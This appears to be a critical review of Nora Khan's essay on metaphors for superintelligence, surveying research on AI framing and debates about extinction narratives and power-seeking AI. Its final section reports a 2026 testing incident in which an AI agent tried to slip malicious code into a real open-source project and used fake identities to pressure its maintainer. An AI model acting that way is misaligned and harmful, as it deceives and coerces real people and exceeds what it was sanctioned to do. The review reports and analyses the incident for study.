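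A detail in Khan's own entry makes the problem worse. Everything bends before a hurricane, she writes, and every contract has its "quiet, two-sentence allowance for an act of God". Such a clause excuses people from obligations that events beyond their control prevent them from meeting. That is fair when a gale sinks a cargo, but a company whose facial recognition system picks out the wrong person would also benefit from having the error treated as an act of God.

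Khan's metaphor is supposed to help people prepare for superintelligence, which they have to do while companies and governments are still deciding what to build. The objection therefore applies even if she meant the image for a mature ASI that had escaped all control, when it might matter very little which company built it. It should worry readers who fear extinction as much as those who care about facial recognition, because both need to know who is making the decisions.

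The glossary does refer to such people in places. Programmers set goals in the scaffolding entry, and the frontline entry mentions geopolitical battles. But the glossary doesn't mention who employs the programmers, and the architect entry leaves out Bostrom's owners of capital.

The new passages don't specify who is responsible for AI either. Khan writes that present AI is "ruthlessly guided" towards extraction and facial recognition, but she doesn't say who guides it. Elsewhere she refers to the systems "we have built", which spreads the responsibility over everyone, including people whom facial recognition misidentifies. In another new note, she admires AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She credits its beauty to its "ML training and self-improvement" and doesn't mention the engineers.

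Two other essays in the Creative AI Lab's reader suggest how she might have dealt with this. Mercedes Bunz, of King's College London, calls technology an "alien" force that nobody can fully predict, but she separates what a technology makes possible from what people decide to do with it. "Too often technology gets blamed for capitalistic interests that hide in it," she writes. Mobile phones made it possible to reach employees at the weekend, but bosses decided that employees should always be available. The same phones also let people look after elderly parents from a distance.

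Murad Khan, then a doctoral student at University College London, discusses a metaphor from Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, who describe AI as a "Nooscope", a set of lenses that magnifies patterns in data and distorts them through its own flaws. A lens meets Nora Khan's main requirement, that the metaphor not be human, and unlike a hurricane, it is made by people. It is a much better metaphor than a storm for facial recognition, but it would be a poor one for a superintelligence, because a lens doesn't pursue anything.

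The 2020 revision corrects the essay's account of speculation but leaves the hurricane, its most memorable image, unchanged. Bunz's distinction would have let Khan keep the image. Even with real storms, people decide where to build houses and whether to pay for a flood wall, and a few sentences about them would have brought in the "people on the ground" from her note.

### Khan's later work on language and AI

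Khan's later work deals more with systems already in use. *Seeing, Naming, Knowing* (2019), a short book on machine vision, preceded the revision and may have helped prompt it. It discusses Project Green Light, a police camera programme in Detroit. Ishan Pal Singh, who introduced a lecture of hers at the University of Michigan in 2025, said the book is about who such systems protect and who they expose. Answering those questions involves naming people, which the hurricane metaphor doesn't encourage.

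A German bookseller listed Khan's next book, *AI Art and the Stakes for Art Criticism*, for publication on 13 October 2026. According to one description, Khan tries in it to move beyond calling machine-made images "dreams or hallucinations". Both words suggest a mind behind the picture, so avoiding them continues the 2015 essay's argument against anthropomorphism. They also draw attention away from the people who built the system and chose its training images, which is closer to the 2020 note's concern.

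The book also discusses museums that place AI art in a grand historical lineage while taking money from technology companies. The publisher's summary of Khan's argument calls the field a hotbed of "strange, uneasy partnerships" between big tech, big art and critics. Khan has some experience of the overlap between art and technology companies. Her note appeared in the *Atlas*, whose co-editor Allado-McDowell had set up a programme at Google AI that brought artists together with machine learning researchers. This link doesn't discredit the *Atlas*, but it shows how close its speculation was to the companies.

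Khan still returns to the question of who chooses the words used for technology. Damiani begins a two-hour podcast interview with her, *Nora N. Khan: Language for Technology*, with the worry that technologists often define how everyone else talks about technology and may be leading people in the wrong direction. In November 2025 Khan gave Stanford University's *Christensen Distinguished Lecture*, "Discernment". The artist Morehshin Allahyari, who introduced her, told the audience that Khan helped people see beyond stories "dominated by corporate interests". Allahyari also pointed out that Stanford was deeply entangled with Silicon Valley.

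### Reprinted and praised, but seldom argued with

According to Khan's CV, Pasquinelli put the essay on the syllabus of "The Abnormal Mind in the Age of Machinic Intelligence", a course at the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe. Assigning it shows that he thought it worth discussing, but he may have done so to disagree with it. He and Khan also sat on a panel together at transmediale in 2017.

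Allahyari and Singh say more about what they value in the essay in their introductions, both of which appear on Khan's website. Allahyari first came across Khan through the essay in 2015, and she praises it for describing the "ethical and affective dimensions" of AI long before the public was aware of them. The praise is fair for the affective dimension, since Khan writes at length about fear and awe, but it is harder to justify for the ethical one, because Khan herself says the original essay made no space for the ethical positions that speculation implies.

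Singh, too, seems to have Khan's later writing in mind. He says the essay "humanizes the felt experience" of living with the opaque systems all around us, rather than humanising technology. This describes a few lines of the 2015 text well, such as the one where people bend like plants towards the "weird light" of their devices. But most of that text is about a machine that didn't exist, and the experience it describes is imagined.

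Both of them were introducing Khan as a speaker, so their job was to recommend her, not to review the essay. Allahyari is also a friend and colleague, who spent a year with Khan at the Eyebeam residency in New York and later made a commission for an exhibition Khan curated. Arns, Vickers and Allado-McDowell judged the essay good enough to publish, but an editor can admire a piece of writing without believing that its metaphors would help anyone survive a superintelligence. Nobody in this group discusses that claim or asks whether a hurricane is a good picture of an ASI. The sharpest criticism of the 2015 essay from the art world seems to be Khan's own, in a footnote.

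## What research and critics say about AI metaphors and risk stories

Khan claimed that people with fitting metaphors for AI would be better equipped to face its risks. For that to be true, metaphors must improve people's attitudes, not just accompany them. Most research so far concerns chatbots and other existing systems rather than superintelligence, so it tests her claim only indirectly.

### What Americans compare AI to

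Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about a thousand people a month through the survey site Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing. The sample matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After discarding unusable answers, including some that read like ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors. A clustering program sorted most of these by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For instance, metaphors about stringing ideas together and about a chef combining ingredients both went under "synthesizer".

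The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only 1% compared AI to a god, and 0.5% (57 people) compared it to a thief. The Terminator appears among the robot comparisons, but the responses contained little of the doomsday imagery that Khan thought filled the popular imagination. Even the people who compared AI to an ocean or a jungle, which are close to Khan's own images, wrote about discovery rather than danger. However, the question was about how AI works, and someone who calls ChatGPT a calculator may still fear a superintelligence.

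Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor automatically. They counted a metaphor as anthropomorphic if a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" in the sentence, and they measured warmth by comparing the metaphor with lists of warm and cold words. The method is crude (it rated "It grinds my gears" as warm), but the trend is clear enough. Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, which is the opposite of what Khan wanted.

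The metaphors were modestly associated with attitudes toward AI. Demographics, the date and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness to adopt AI. The 20 metaphors added three percentage points for trust and two for adoption, and scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism added another six and five. "God" and "brain" were associated with more trust, and "thief" with less. The strongest predictor was how much people already used AI.

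None of this shows that a metaphor produces trust. People may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, and heavy use may lead to both. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish cause and effect, since they surveyed each person only once. Everyone also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers.

### Experiments with machines, tools and companions

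Chen, Kim and colleagues (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025) tested whether a metaphor changes minds by randomly assigning 470 American adults with no expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos, each under five minutes long, presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and account of how the models learn. Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much they thought such models had each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

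People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They credited the models with more emotion and thought, but not more bodily sensation. The effect remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video had mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later among 604 new participants. A metaphor can therefore change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes.

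In the survey, the metaphor "friend" was associated with higher trust. That association needs careful reading because, in the experiment, viewers of the companion video trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

Human-like wording seems to matter less than an explicit comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people who had read several pages about AI. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared the two styles on 13 measures, covering responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the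 other. Wording may still matter on narrower points, as *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that making the AI the subject of a sentence affects whom readers hold responsible.

Hou and colleagues gave 97 of their participants articles about catastrophic risk instead. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but there was no clear evidence that they became more worried about losing control of AI. The claims in a text seem to affect readers' views of AI more than whether the text makes AI sound human.

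Khan blamed fictional villains such as SHODAN and the Cylons for distorting people's expectations. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, offers little support for this claim. People who read a text framing AI as "social progress" favoured AI more than people who read a "Pandora's box" version, but pictures of menacing film AIs did not change opinions. But seeing a single picture in a survey is a weak test of how years of watching films affect people.

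### Changing minds and improving them

People's attitudes to AI can change without becoming more accurate. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested metaphors and definitions of AI on 8,255 people, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its main report, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. This description seemed to reassure participants who had said that AI might one day take over.

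The institute counts that as a success. But Bostrom's paperclip agent doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, so these people had a poor reason to feel reassured, whether or not a takeover is likely. The institute does admit that the description may make AI seem objective and free of error.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring judgement. In their second experiment, participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants.

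This gives Khan some support, because a non-human description made people slightly more alert to a warning sign. It didn't necessarily make them more accurate, since half of the self-contradictory answers were correct. The machine video also explained how a language model generates text, and that explanation, rather than the image, may have caused the effect.

Stories may also help by bringing more dangers to mind. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who read no story mostly named worse health, lost services and breaches of privacy. People who read stories named a wider range of harms, and those who also discussed them named the widest, including political and cultural harms. The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. It was 2.3 without a story,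 2.9 with one and 3.7 with a story and discussion. The maximum for the study's 17 categories is about 4.1.

That is the best evidence for Khan's hope that speculation makes people alert. But a longer list of dangers doesn't show which are likely. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about Bostrom's "wonderful stories", which make a risk easy to talk about without showing that it is the greatest one.

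### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics often complain that stories of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none.

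The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment. Throughout, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

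The paper's title slightly overstates what the second experiment found, but the results count against the idea that worry about extinction simply replaces worry about everything else. They don't show how stories about extinction affect governments or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation remain an open question.

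### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that superintelligence stories serve the people building AI. Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. Their warnings make them look like reluctant guardians whose work is too important for ordinary business standards and too urgent for democratic debate, and make their product sound powerful enough to justify vast investment. Meanwhile, he writes, politicians draft rules for hypothetical systems and neglect the warehouse workers whose handheld devices already time their movements.

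His best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. The episode shows that money and staff loyalty could defeat a board meant to restrain the company. It doesn't show that the warnings were insincere, let alone false.

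O'Sullivan also objects to executives who talk about artificial general intelligence as though it were a force of nature that nobody chose to build. Khan's hurricane metaphor gives the same impression, though she had no company to promote.

A story can serve someone's interests and still be true. Insurers profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction drove investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made people worry. O'Sullivan himself grants that safety theorists clarified questions of control, and that Bostrom organised incoherent fears into "a rigorous framework".

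People who want to stop the companies also use the same story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Konstantinou, a novelist who teaches English at the University of Maryland, reviews the book in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". The label is partly literal, since Yudkowsky wrote a 660,000-word Harry Potter novel. Konstantinou thinks Yudkowsky's fiction has also shaped how people in Silicon Valley understand their own work.

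He mainly objects to the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seize power. He may want to cross the street, he writes, but that doesn't compel him to conquer the city. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares wrongly treat an AI that seeks some power as one that seeks as much as possible, and that they have unwittingly modelled it on a greedy Silicon Valley billionaire. If so, they have made the same mistake that Yudkowsky himself found in the bug-eyed monsters on pulp magazine covers. The objection works well against an AI with a modest goal but not against the paperclip agent, whose goal has no limit, so its strength depends largely on which kind of goal real systems acquire.

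Konstantinou says he wouldn't have written the review if he thought it wise to dismiss the danger. He is more afraid that powerful AI will obey a handful of executives and military leaders. He also worries about what belief in near-certain doom could justify, and quotes Bostrom's suggestion that some technologies might require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This may be what Khan had in mind when she criticised Bostrom in her 2020 note.

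The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is harsher about Bostrom, and less accurate. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom doesn't say that it would; in his account, power is only a means to the software's existing goal. Grba is more convincing when he says that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, and Khan's glossary is safer to read as a set of such metaphors.

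### An AI agent with fake accounts

In 2015 Bostrom and Khan could only imagine how a capable machine might get around people, but there is now a small real example. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks in July 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. During the testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, describes fake online identities created to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The institute's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts and no known harm.

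According to the paper, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In October, AISI published a follow-up post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

Khan's **agent** metaphor fits this case best, because the system pursued its task even though that meant attacking a stranger's project. The **search party** also fits, if it brings back a solution that nobody wanted. The **swarm** fits in part, because one system posed as several invented people, somewhat like the AI with many bodies in Ann Leckie's novel.

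The **hurricane** and the **star system** fit badly. A hurricane can't impersonate anyone, and a star system is too remote to put pressure on one particular person, as this AI did. The **sovereign** also fits badly, because the AI had no authority over the project and needed the maintainer's approval. The incident somewhat weakens O'Sullivan's claim that superintelligence theory was "utterly disconnected" from real AI development. But the testers had given the agents a hacking task, so the agents' behavior is little evidence of whether an AI with an ordinary job would seek power.

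The case fits poorly with Khan's rule that the images should be non-human. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so it isn't surprising that they use human tactics. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" society. This non-human image captures AI's origin in human writing, but it doesn't convey that AI can pursue goals. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl compares superintelligence to Gaia, the idea of the Earth as one self-regulating system, and says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His image includes people, but it is too broad to help anyone recognise a fake account.

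The image of AI as an "impostor" would help, because a maintainer who thinks of AI as a possible impostor might check who is behind a message from a stranger. Although the image is a human one, Bostrom's warning against anthropomorphism doesn't rule it out, as long as it describes what the system did and not what it felt.
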